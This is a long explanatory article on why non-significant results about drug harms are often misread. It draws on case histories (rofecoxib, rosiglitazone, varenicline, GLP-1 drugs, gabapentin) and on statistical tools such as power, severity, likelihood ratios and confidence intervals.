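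A careful researcher could reasonably answer "impossible to determine" when the probability is 87%. But the probability falls gradually as the p value rises and is about 97.5% both just below and just above 0.05, so caution alone does not explain why researchers' answers depended on that cut-off.

Researchers did better when they had to recommend one of the drugs. More of them chose Drug A despite a p value above 0.05, although the cut-off still influenced them. The cut-off had less influence when the decision affected them personally.

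*Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (McShane and Gal, 2017) found that statisticians make the same error, though somewhat less often than other researchers. McShane and colleagues also describe an older study in which people in psychology departments read six false statements about a p value of 0.01. Only 6 of the 30 statistics teachers, 4 of the 39 other teachers and none of the 44 students recognized that all six were false.

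AI models may make the same mistake when researchers ask them to summarize a trial. In 2024, McShane and colleagues put their questions to 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 100 times for each p value and wording. On the question about a new patient's recovery, every version of ChatGPT gave markedly different answers for p values of 0.049 and 0.051. Adding the American Statistical Association's advice against relying on a threshold did not solve the problem. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results may not apply to current models.

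These questions concerned survival and recovery, and people may be more careful when the outcome is a harm. If they are not, they could overlook a lot of evidence. Suppose that 8% of patients on a drug have serious bleeding, compared with 5% on placebo, and the p value is 0.20. If an increase and a decrease seemed equally likely beforehand, the drug now has about a 90% probability of increasing bleeding. Someone who looks only at whether the result is significant would conclude that the drug has no effect on bleeding.

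## What happened with drugs whose harm results were not significant?

Larger or longer studies sometimes show whether a drug with a non-significant harm result does cause that harm. The painkiller rofecoxib did cause heart attacks, although an early trial reported no significant difference. The evidence on whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone causes heart attacks remained inconclusive. A large trial did not support concerns that varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, causes psychiatric harm. Several suspected harms of semaglutide and related drugs for diabetes and obesity remain uncertain.

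### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped rofecoxib would be easier on the stomach. A trial called ADVANTAGE compared the two drugs for 12 weeks in 5,557 patients with osteoarthritis. *Gastrointestinal Tolerability and Effectiveness of Rofecoxib versus Naproxen* (Lisse, Perlman and colleagues, 2003) reported that 5.9% of patients on rofecoxib stopped taking it because of stomach and bowel problems, compared with 8.1% on naproxen. It found no statistically significant difference in other adverse events.

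Those other events included five heart attacks on rofecoxib and one on naproxen. Mocsary (2014), in *Statistically Insignificant Deaths*, gives the published p value as 0.2, which agrees with the 22% from the coin-toss calculation for a split of 5 to 1. The relative risk was about 5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 43 by the approximate method used earlier, so the trial did not come close to ruling out a large increase in heart attacks.

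ADVANTAGE was also too short to reveal much about heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) reports a median of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients per year in the comparison groups of rofecoxib trials. At that rate, 2,800 patients would have, on average, about one heart attack in 12 weeks. If rofecoxib doubled the risk, the same number of patients taking it would have about two.

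The published counts were also in dispute. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the paper did not mention the cardiac deaths of three participants. Mocsary quotes emails about one of them, a 73-year-old woman. A Merck doctor judged that she had probably died of a heart attack, and a superior replied, "I would prefer unknown cause of death so we don't raise concerns." Merck's lawyer said that the company had given the FDA all its trial data and that the emails were part of a legitimate scientific debate about the cause of death.

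Mocsary counts all three deaths as heart attacks on rofecoxib, which gives a split of 8 to 1 and a significant coin-toss p value of 0.04. Counting only two gives a split of 7 to 1 and a p value of 0.07, which is not significant. Whether the paper reported a significant difference in heart attacks could therefore depend on how one death was classified.

Merck's marketing division had designed the trial for marketing purposes, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of a 2008 review of internal documents. Merck disputed this, and its head of scientific affairs said the reviewers had relied on a limited selection of documents, according to MM+M.

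By the time the ADVANTAGE paper came out, there was stronger evidence of harm. In 2000, VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients, had found roughly four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen. Its investigators suggested that naproxen protects the heart. That protection could explain the whole difference only if naproxen prevented about three in four heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues combined 11 observational studies and estimated that it prevents about one in seven.

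Jüni and colleagues combined the randomized trials of rofecoxib in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The relative risk of heart attack was 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

Even if the excess came mainly from comparisons with naproxen, as defenders of the drug could argue, the placebo comparisons did not rule out a tripling of heart attack risk either. The relative risk in those comparisons was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12.

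The trial that ended rofecoxib's sales, APPROVe, tested whether the drug could prevent polyps in the bowel. The investigators assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or placebo for three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported these results:

| Outcome | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
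|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed event caused by a blood clot | 46 patients | 26 patients | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| Cardiac events, mostly heart attacks | 31 | 12 | 2.80 (1.44 to 5.45) |
| Strokes and brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain | 15 | 7 | 2.32 (0.89 to 6.74) |

Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide in September 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. In APPROVe, the drug caused about one extra clotting event for every 140 patients who took it for a year.

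APPROVe had fewer than half as many patients as ADVANTAGE, but its follow-up was much longer. Its investigators recorded 30 heart attacks over about 6,400 patient-years, compared with 6 over at most 1,300 patient-years in ADVANTAGE.

Researchers also disagreed with Merck about how soon the risk began. Event rates in APPROVe were similar in the two groups for the first 18 months, and Merck said there was no excess risk in that period. Jüni and colleagues objected that the relative risk in trials shorter than six months was 2.33, although the confidence interval, from 0.90 to 6.03, included 1 (no effect). The final analysis of APPROVe, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), added data collected after patients stopped treatment and found the results compatible with an early increase in risk. The similar rates in the first 18 months had therefore been weak evidence that short-term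 use was safe.

Mocsary argues that US securities law gave companies a reason to avoid significant results. While rofecoxib was on sale, several federal courts held that a company did not have to tell investors about adverse events unless their number was statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2011, in a case about a cold remedy and loss of smell.

### Rosiglitazone

Regulators approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, point out that trials of modest size and length are enough to show this effect. Such trials record few heart attacks, so none of the early ones could provide much evidence about the drug's effect on the heart.

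In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials that recorded 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. More patients had taken rosiglitazone, so the totals cannot be compared directly. By comparing patients within each trial, they estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% and a p value of 0.03.

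The announcement alarmed patients and doctors, but many of the trials had recorded one heart attack or none, and a few more or fewer could have changed whether the result was significant. Some statisticians who reanalyzed the trials by other methods obtained intervals consistent with no effect.

The manufacturer was already running a larger trial, RECORD, in 4,447 patients. One group added rosiglitazone to their existing diabetes drug, and the other took a combination of two older drugs. After an average of five and a half years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group had died of cardiovascular causes or been hospitalized for them. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16.

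This was fairly good evidence against a large increase in cardiovascular problems overall, but the alarm had been about heart attacks. There were 64 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 56 in the comparison group, for a hazard ratio of 1.14 and an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. RECORD was therefore compatible both with no effect and with the 43% increase estimated in 2007. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 250 heart attacks for 80% power to detect an increase of that size, and RECORD had 120.

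The trial's design also made its result less reassuring. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, and this may have affected which events they reported. The main analysis counted patients in their assigned group even if they later stopped the drug. This method preserves the benefits of random assignment, but when people stop taking a harmful drug, it makes the groups look more alike. Singh and Loke warn that it can give false reassurance about safety and recommend also analyzing patients by the treatment they actually took.

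RECORD did confirm one harm. Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone, with 61 cases against 29.

In 2010, the FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone and European regulators suspended its sale. Independent researchers then re-examined patient records from the RECORD trial and obtained similar results, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. The new review addressed doubts about how the investigators had classified events, but the trial had still recorded too few heart attacks. It is still uncertain whether rosiglitazone modestly raises the risk of heart attack. The episode also led the FDA to require evidence on cardiovascular risk for new diabetes drugs.

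Singh and Loke describe a similar problem with pioglitazone, a closely related drug. In a trial of about 5,200 patients, 14 people on pioglitazone and 6 on placebo developed bladder tumors. The investigators excluded 11 of the tumors because they judged that these had appeared too soon after treatment began for the drug to have caused them. That left 6 on pioglitazone and 3 on placebo, a difference that looks like chance. Singh and Loke think a year is long enough for the drug to accelerate a cancer, so they kept the early tumors and removed only a benign one from the placebo group. Their relative risk was 2.83, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 7.85.

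They call this "conclusive proof" that pioglitazone causes bladder cancer, which is too strong because the interval almost reaches 1 and depends on the reclassification of one tumor. But the original investigators had little basis for reassurance, because they excluded more than half of the evidence.

### Varenicline

Varenicline went on sale in 2006, and doctors and patients soon reported depression, aggression and suicidal behavior among people taking it. The trials before approval could not show whether the drug was responsible. Psychiatric illness and heart disease are common among smokers, but according to Singh and Loke, the developers had largely excluded people with these conditions.

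In 2009 the FDA gave varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, the most prominent kind of warning it issues. Case reports can't show how often such effects would have happened without the drug, and quitting smoking can itself cause low mood and irritability. But regulators often have to act on case reports. Singh and Loke cite a review which found that about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on them.

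In 2011, Singh, Loke and others raised a second concern about varenicline. They combined 14 placebo-controlled trials and found a significant increase in serious cardiovascular events, which occurred in about 1.1% of patients on varenicline and 0.8% on placebo. The next year, Judith Prochaska and Joan Hilton combined 22 trials but counted only events during treatment or shortly afterward. They found 34 events on varenicline and 18 on placebo, in groups of unequal size. The difference was 0.27 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.63. This non-significant result weakened the case against the drug but did not rule out harm, because the upper bound would mean one extra event in every 160 patients.

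To test the psychiatric concern, the FDA required a much larger trial, which became known as EAGLES. Investigators assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, another drug called bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo. They then counted moderate and severe psychiatric events:

| Smokers | Varenicline | Placebo | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
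|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 24 of 999 (2.4%) | −1.3 (−2.4 to −0.2) |
| Psychiatric history | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) | +1.6 (−0.4 to +3.6) |

For smokers without a psychiatric history, the confidence interval excluded any increase. For smokers with such a history, it excluded an increase of more than one event per 28 patients, but not a smaller one. EAGLES also had too few suicide attempts to estimate varenicline's effect on them. The FDA concluded that the risk was lower than it had suspected and removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

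The warning had been in place for more than seven years, and how much harm it caused depended on what smokers did instead of taking varenicline. In EAGLES, about 22% of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with about 16% on nicotine patches and 9% on placebo. If fear of varenicline led 1,000 smokers to use patches instead, roughly 60 fewer would still have been off cigarettes after six months. If they tried to quit without any drug, about 120 fewer would have been. Some of these extra quitters would have started smoking again later, but smoking eventually kills up to half of those who continue.

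These losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the smokers who would have quit. A suicide by someone taking varenicline is easier to connect with the drug, whether or not the drug caused it.

The early varenicline trials left out many of the people at greatest risk, and doctors could not have known from those trials alone that concern about the drug would later subside. A large trial soon after the first reports of harm would have shortened the period in which smokers had to choose without good evidence.

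### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as semaglutide, imitate a hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. About 5% of adults in Sweden filled a prescription for one in 2025. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) reviews the evidence on seven suspected harms. NAION, which appears in the table, is a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve that can cause blindness.

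| Suspected harm | Results of randomized trials | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder and bile duct disease | Relative risk 1.37 (1.23 to 1.52) in 76 trials | The drugs increase the risk |
| Worsening of diabetic eye disease | 76% increase in one semaglutide trial, but no increase shown in others | Probably an early effect of rapidly falling blood sugar in people who already have the disease |
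| Acute pancreatitis | Most analyses near 1, but one found 1.44 (1.09 to 1.89) | A large overall increase is unlikely |
| Thyroid cancer | Odds ratios of 1.55 (1.05 to 2.27) and 1.37 (0.82 to 2.31) in two analyses | Uncertain |
| NAION | 8 cases against 4, odds ratio 1.53 (0.53 to 4.44) | Uncertain |
| Suicidal behavior and self-harm | No increase found, with 33 events among 32,354 patients on the drugs in one analysis | Little about patients at high risk, whom many trials excluded |
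| Intestinal obstruction | No increase found, but very few events | Uncertain |

The trials could settle the question about gallbladder disease because it is fairly common. NAION is so rare that 64 of the 69 trials in one analysis had no cases. Even for a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial would need 235,000 patients per group to detect a doubling of the risk, as calculated earlier, and no company is likely to run a trial that large.

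Combining trials does not fully solve the problem. Another analysis found three confirmed NAION cases on semaglutide or a related drug and five on placebo. A third reported nearly four times the odds of NAION on semaglutide, but Ueda has limited confidence in that figure because its event counts don't match those in other reports. With only about a dozen cases, a few disagreements over diagnosis can reverse the apparent effect.

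Observational studies include many more patients, and those that Ueda considers better designed mostly estimate that the drugs raise the risk of NAION by 20% to 90%. But people take the drugs for diabetes and obesity, and people with these conditions may be more prone to NAION anyway. The European Medicines Agency lists NAION as a very rare side effect of semaglutide and advises patients who develop it to stop the drug. Two American associations of eye specialists instead emphasize the uncertainty and warn that stopping could do many patients more harm.

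The two thyroid cancer analyses have similar estimates and largely overlapping intervals, so they don't contradict each other even though only one is significant. Both are compatible with a small increase and with an increase of more than 100%. A larger analysis might still leave the original concern unresolved, because that concern came from rodent studies and was about medullary thyroid cancer. This type makes up only 1% to 2% of human thyroid cancers, and most later research has counted all types together.

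The trials provide even less evidence about patients who have already had pancreatitis, who have the most reason to worry. SELECT, a semaglutide trial, included 69 such patients, and none had pancreatitis again during the trial. If half were taking semaglutide, the upper bound on their risk was still about 8%. Ueda notes that many other trials excluded these patients.

The best chance to compare some of these drugs with placebo may also have passed. Now that GLP-1 drugs have proven benefits, investigators often test new ones against older ones. In the main cardiovascular trial of tirzepatide, for example, the comparison group took dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug. Such a trial can't reveal a harm that both drugs cause equally often.

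Ueda argues that most of these uncertainties should not change treatment for patients at low risk. If NAION is very rare, even doubling the risk would add few cases, while the drugs' benefits can be substantial. Someone who has already lost sight in one eye to NAION faces a much higher risk in the other, so doubling that risk could matter a great deal. For that person, the lack of a significant difference in the trials provides almost no guidance.

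### What case histories can show

Authors choose cases like these because of how they ended. People remember ADVANTAGE because rofecoxib later proved dangerous, but a harmless drug can produce the same result. If six heart attacks occur in a trial of a drug that has no effect on the heart, there is an 11% chance that at least five will be in the drug group. Many harmless drugs must have had such results, but hardly anyone writes about those cases.

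Other cases are missing because nobody discovered the harm. Harm is most likely to go undiscovered when a drug slightly raises the risk of a common illness. Collecting more famous cases would not correct for either omission.

The four histories can't show how often non-significant harm results are misleading. To find out, researchers would have to collect a large set of such results, chosen without regard to what happened later, and follow up every drug with studies that could detect the harm.

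## When is a non-significant result evidence that there is no harm?

A non-significant result is evidence against a harm only to the extent that the harm, if real, would probably have produced a significant one. People often argue that a study meets this condition because it had enough power. That argument fails if the power calculation assumed a larger harm than the one in dispute, or a higher base rate than the study's patients had. Even a sound power calculation describes the study as planned and does not account for what the investigators then observed.

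### The gabapentin trials

Gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, is a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain. In the 2000s, patients and their families sued its manufacturer, Pfizer, claiming the drug had caused suicides and suicide attempts. The FDA's *Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality* (2008) combined 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 epilepsy drugs. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in 104 of 27,863 patients on the drugs and 38 of 16,029 on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.80 (confidence interval 1.24 to 2.66). Only 28 of these trials tested gabapentin, and in them suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in two of 2,903 patients on gabapentin and one of 2,029 on placebo.

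Robert Gibbons, a biostatistician and expert witness for Pfizer, argued that the gabapentin data showed no increased risk. He calculated that the trials had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18, assuming a base rate of 0.22%. Sander Greenland, a statistician working for the plaintiffs, disputed this calculation and later used it as a warning to other researchers. In *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, Greenland (2012) objects to both numbers behind it.

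The base rate of 0.22% came from the placebo patients in trials of all 11 drugs. In the gabapentin trials, the rate on placebo was 1 in 2,029, or about 0.05%. Greenland finds this gap unsurprising, because 7% of the patients in the gabapentin trials had psychiatric conditions, compared with 29% in the other trials. If the base rate in the gabapentin trials had been 0.22% and gabapentin had no effect, the trials should have recorded about 11 events, and the chance of three or fewer was about 1 in 200.

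Gibbons's relative risk of 3.18 was the figure that gave 80% power. The plaintiffs had not claimed that gabapentin tripled the risk. US courts often look for a doubling, on the theory that if a drug doubles a risk, half of the cases among its users would not have happened without it. Greenland thinks this theory is wrong in general but finds the threshold useful. The power to detect a doubling was below 25% with the borrowed base rate and below 10% with the rate in the gabapentin trials.

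The trials recorded only three events, so no split between the groups could have been significant. Even if all three had been in the gabapentin group, chance alone would produce that result about 20% of the time, because more patients took gabapentin than placebo. Greenland's confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.11 to 41, so the trials contain almost no information about whether gabapentin makes people suicidal.

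In May 2009, the federal judge Patti Saris allowed the plaintiffs' experts to testify in *In re Neurontin Marketing, Sales Practices, and Products Liability Litigation* (Saris, 2009). She held that the lack of a significant result for gabapentin alone did not settle the matter, particularly since the results for the whole class of drugs were significant. Ten days later, a New York state judge reached the same conclusion in *Matter of Neurontin Prod. Liab. Litig* (Friedman, 2009) and noted that nobody had run a large placebo-controlled trial to test whether gabapentin causes suicidal behavior.

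Gibbons had a better argument about the class of drugs. He pointed out that lamotrigine and topiramate accounted for 61% of the events but only 38% of the patients. For the other nine drugs, the FDA's counts add up to 37 events among 17,256 patients on the drugs and 19 among 9,988 on placebo. These crude totals, which ignore differences between trials, give a relative risk of only 1.13. The confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.96, so it still includes almost a doubling of the risk.

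### High power with 48 events against 32

Greenland's other example is an imaginary trial with over 85% power to detect a doubling of the risk of an adverse event. Of the 1,000 patients assigned to a new treatment, 48 have an adverse event, compared with 32 of the 1,000 assigned to placebo. The difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

The data fit a doubling of the risk better than they fit no effect, so they do not support the conclusion that the treatment probably does not double the risk and may well be harmless. The observed relative risk is 1.5, which in proportional terms is closer to 2 than to 1. The p value for the hypothesis of a doubling is 0.20, about three times the p value for no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, meaning that the data are about 2.3 times as probable if the treatment doubles the risk as they are if it has no effect.

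This can happen because a result can fit a doubling of risk better than no effect before it is large enough to be significant. In a trial like this one, the observed relative risk has to reach about 1.55 to be significant, but only about 1.41 to favor a doubling. With 32 events on placebo, 46 to 49 events on the treatment would be non-significant but fit a doubling better.

Power does matter to someone who knows only that the result was non-significant. About 95% of such trials would have a non-significant result if the treatment had no effect, compared with about 13% if it doubled the risk, so a non-significant result favors no effect over a doubled risk by about 7 to 1. If the power were 10%, the figures would be 95% and 90%, and the result would be almost no evidence either way. But anyone who can see the counts of 48 and 32 should use them, and here they reverse the conclusion. *A power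 fallacy* (Wagenmakers, Verhagen and colleagues, 2015) describes the general mistake as assuming that what is true of experiments on average is true of each one. An individual experiment can be uninformative despite high power, or highly informative despite low power.

### Calculating power from the observed difference

Investigators sometimes try to avoid choosing an arbitrary effect size by calculating power from the difference they observed, as the 2013 survey of 12 drug trials did. Statisticians call the result observed power. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended power calculations after a non-significant result, and at least two journals had a policy of asking authors for them.

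As noted earlier, this figure largely restates the p value. Both come from the observed difference divided by its standard error, so for an ordinary two-sided test with a cut-off of 0.05, each p value has its own observed power:

| p value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 44% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 5% |

A trial of any size with a p value of 0.44 would therefore give a figure close to the 13% that Phillips and colleagues reported for the clopidogrel trial.

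Hoenig and Heisey also show that people who use observed power draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose one study has a p value of 0.07 and observed power of 44%, and another has a p value of 0.50 and observed power of 10%. The first study gives stronger evidence against there being no effect, because its p value is lower. But advocates of observed power say the first study better supports no effect, because it failed to find a significant difference despite its higher power.

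This criticism does not apply to every power calculation made after a study ends. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that researchers treat power as desirable when they calculate it beforehand and suspect when they calculate it afterward, and the timing is indeed not the main problem. A reader can ask whether a finished trial could have detected a doubling of heart attacks, an effect size that matters to patients. The answer can show that "no significant difference" was likely whether or not the drug doubled heart attacks, but it cannot replace an analysis of the results.

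### Cohen's rule and Mayo's severity

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist who did much to popularize power calculations, thought that high power could justify a conclusion of no important effect. In the method he described in a 1988 textbook, researchers choose an effect small enough to be negligible, then make the study large enough to have high power to detect it. If the result is non-significant, they may conclude that the true effect is no larger than the negligible one. The risk of error is the chance that the study would have missed such an effect.

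Cohen called it "always strictly invalid" to conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect at all. His rule also requires far larger samples than most harm data can provide. If the largest acceptable increase over a base rate of 1% were one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 163,000 patients per group for 80% power, as calculated earlier.

Hoenig and Heisey object that Cohen's rule fixes the risk of error before the study and does not update it with the results. In their example, the observed difference is 2 and the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The power to detect a difference of 4 is about 97%, so Cohen's reasoning would rule out a difference of 4, even though the interval includes it. The conflict is slight here because 4 is barely inside the interval. The objection is stronger in Greenland's example, where Cohen's reasoning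 would treat results of 32 against 32 and 48 against 32 alike, although the second is much more worrying.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, replied to Greenland in a 2016 post on her blog, Error Statistics. She accepts his arithmetic but blames people who misuse power. She argues that a non-significant result in a study with high power to detect a doubling of risk is evidence that the risk has less than doubled, but not that it is unchanged. She thinks Greenland's example is a problem only for someone who concludes that the risk is unchanged.

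Mayo also thinks power is too crude, because it treats a result just below the cut-off the same as one far below it. She prefers a measure called severity. For the claim that a harm is smaller than some size, severity is the probability that the trial would have observed a larger difference than it did if the harm were that size. If this probability is high, the claim has passed a severe test. The table gives this probability for Greenland's result and for a trial of the same size with 32 events in each group.

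| Claim about the treatment | Severity, 48 events against 32 | Severity, 32 events against 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk by less than 10% | 8% | 65% |
| Raises the risk by less than 25% | 21% | 82% |
| Raises the risk by less than 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Less than doubles the risk | 90% | Over 99% |
| Less than triples the risk | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 48 events against 32, there is fairly good evidence that the treatment less than doubles the risk, but very poor evidence that it raises the risk by less than 10%. The likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favor of a doubling over no effect is consistent with this, because an increase of about 50% fits the data better than either.

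Mayo and Greenland disagree less than their exchange suggests. Greenland wants researchers to replace power with the p value for each alternative that matters. For a doubling, the two-sided p value is 0.20 and the one-sided p value is 0.10. Subtracting the one-sided value from 1 gives the severity, 90%. In the comments on Mayo's post, Greenland attributed much of the trouble to the habit of sorting p values into "reject" and "don't reject," then treating "don't reject" as "accept."

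Severity also shows how little evidence the gabapentin trials provide about harm. There were only three events, so the difference could have been larger than the one observed only if all three had occurred on gabapentin. This would happen about 41% of the time if the drug doubled the risk, and still only about 82% of the time if it raised the risk tenfold. The trials therefore did not severely test even the claim that gabapentin raises the risk less than tenfold.

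### Likelihood ratios for benefits

Severity considers one possible harm at a time, while a likelihood ratio compares that harm directly with no effect. When the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the likelihood ratio (LR) for no effect over an alternative can be calculated from a trial's published results:

ln(LR) = A²/2 − zA

Here z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, and A is the effect under the alternative hypothesis divided by the same standard error. Relative risks must first be converted to logarithms. In Greenland's example, z is 1.81 and A is 3.10, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about −0.8 and the likelihood ratio is 0.44. Its inverse, 2.3, is the ratio in favor of a doubling.

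In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023) applied this formula to 169 non-significant results for the main outcomes of trials published in six leading medical journals in 2021. For each result, they compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that the treatment had the benefit investigators used to choose the trial's size.

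| Likelihood ratio for no effect over the planned benefit | Share of 169 results |
|---|---|
| Below 1 (favors the benefit) | 9% |
| Above 10 | 69% |
| Above 100 | 52% |
| Above 1,000 | 30% |

A likelihood ratio of 100 would change most people's minds. If a treatment could only have the planned benefit or no effect, someone who thought the two equally likely would now be 99% sure that it had no effect. Even someone who began 90% sure of the benefit would now be about 92% sure that there was none. About half of these non-significant results were therefore good evidence that the treatment did not work as well as investigators had hoped, so such results should not all be dismissed as inconclusive.

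The p value was a poor guide to which results were convincing, since its correlation with the likelihood ratio was only 0.16. A trial of fetal surgery for a hernia of the diaphragm found a relative risk of survival of 1.27, close to the planned 1.36. The result was non-significant but favored the planned benefit over no effect by 5 to 1. A trial of two skin disinfectants found a relative risk of infection of 0.97, far from the planned 0.67, and the result favored no effect by about 15,000 to 1.

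How strongly a non-significant result supports no effect depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. The hazard ratio was 0.89 in a trial of celecoxib for colon cancer and 0.88 in a trial of a monitoring system for heart failure, with similar confidence intervals. But the likelihood ratio for no effect versus the planned benefit was about 1 for celecoxib and 9.6 for the monitoring system, mainly because the heart failure investigators had planned for a much larger benefit. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that investigators may exaggerate the expected benefit to justify a smaller trial, which makes it easier for a non-significant result to favor no effect.

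Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios*, found the same dependence in meta-analyses with p values between 0.05 and 0.20. When they compared no effect with a small effect, 20% of the meta-analyses favored no effect. The share rose to 55% for a medium effect and 75% for a large one. When they compared no effect with the effect each meta-analysis had observed, none favored no effect, because the observed effect always fits the data best.

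### Why rare harms are different

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's finding does not apply to rare harms, because investigators choose a trial's size to detect a benefit. If a trial has 80% power to detect the planned benefit and then finds no difference at all, the likelihood ratio for no effect over that benefit is about 50. For a rare harm, the standard error is usually much larger relative to the effect that matters. A trial with gabapentin's standard error that found no difference at all would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 for no effect over a doubling.

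For harms, the likelihood ratio depends mainly on the number of events. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size with the same number of events in each. Each event has a one in two chance of occurring in the drug group if the drug has no effect, and a two in three chance if the drug doubles the risk. One event in each group is therefore 1.125 times as probable under no effect as under a doubling, and each further pair multiplies the ratio by 1.125.

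| Events in each group | Likelihood ratio for no effect over a doubling | Patients per group if the base rate is 1% | Patients per group if the base rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 111 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The median likelihood ratio in Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's study was 116. For a harm with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial would need about 40,000 patients per group, with equal numbers of events in each, to provide evidence that strong against a doubling of the risk. The median trial surveyed by Phillips and colleagues, with 278 patients in each of two groups, would have about three events per group at a base rate of 1%. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1.4, which would raise a 50% belief that the drug is harmless to only 58%.

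Researchers also rarely specify before a trial how large an increase in a harm would matter, so whoever analyzes the results can compare "no effect" with whichever increase suits their argument. The two events on gabapentin and one on placebo are equally probable whether the drug has no effect or doubles the risk. They are 1.2 times as probable if the drug has no effect as they are under Gibbons's relative risk of 3.18, and 2.5 times as probable as they are under a tenfold increase. None of these ratios should change anyone's mind much. A doctor who suspected gabapentin because similar drugs seemed to raise the risk would have almost as much reason to suspect it after seeing the trials.

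*Approaches for reporting and interpreting statistically nonsignificant findings in evidence syntheses* (Sharifan, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed likelihood ratios and several other proposals for interpreting non-significant results. It found no consensus on which to use, and nobody had tested any of the methods with the people who would rely on them.

### Would the harm have shown itself?

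Finding no harm is evidence of safety to the degree that the trial would have detected the harm if it existed. The same trial can therefore provide much stronger evidence about some harms than others. RECORD, the large trial of rosiglitazone described earlier, had more than 640 deaths and hospitalizations from cardiovascular causes, divided almost equally between the groups. By the formula above, that result favors no effect over a 43% increase in these events by more than 40,000 to 1. There were only 120 heart attacks, and the result for those favors no effect over a 43% increase by just 1.7 to 1. The result for cardiovascular deaths and hospitalizations is also weak evidence against a smaller increase, favoring no effect over a 10% increase by only about 2.4 to 1.

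These ratios also hold only if the trial could have revealed the harm. RECORD's design could have hidden some harm, for the reasons given earlier, so the evidence against a 43% increase is weaker than 40,000 to 1. Many of the gabapentin trials excluded psychiatric patients, according to the plaintiffs' experts, and in some the participants took only a single tablet. Enrolling more patients of the same kind would not have fixed these problems.

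When a harm almost never occurs without the drug, seeing no cases can be strong evidence that the drug does not cause it. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, seeing no cases among 3,000 patients is 20 times as likely with a harmless drug as with one that harms 1 in 1,000. For a drug that harms 1 in 10,000, the ratio is only 1.35. If investigators would have recorded only half of the cases, the ratio of 20 falls to about 4.5.

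## What do confidence intervals add to harm reporting?

A likelihood ratio compares no effect with a harm of one particular size, so someone has to choose that size. A confidence interval doesn't require this choice, and readers can decide for themselves whether harms near its upper bound would matter. But people often check only whether the interval includes "no effect", which adds nothing to the p value.

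### How to read the upper bound

In the pioglitazone trial described earlier, Singh and Loke estimated a relative risk of 2.83 for bladder cancer, with an interval from 1.02 to 7.85. The upper bound means the trial did not rule out a risk nearly eight times the usual one. Effects near 2.83 fit the data much better than effects near either end of the interval, so the upper bound does not make an eightfold risk likely.

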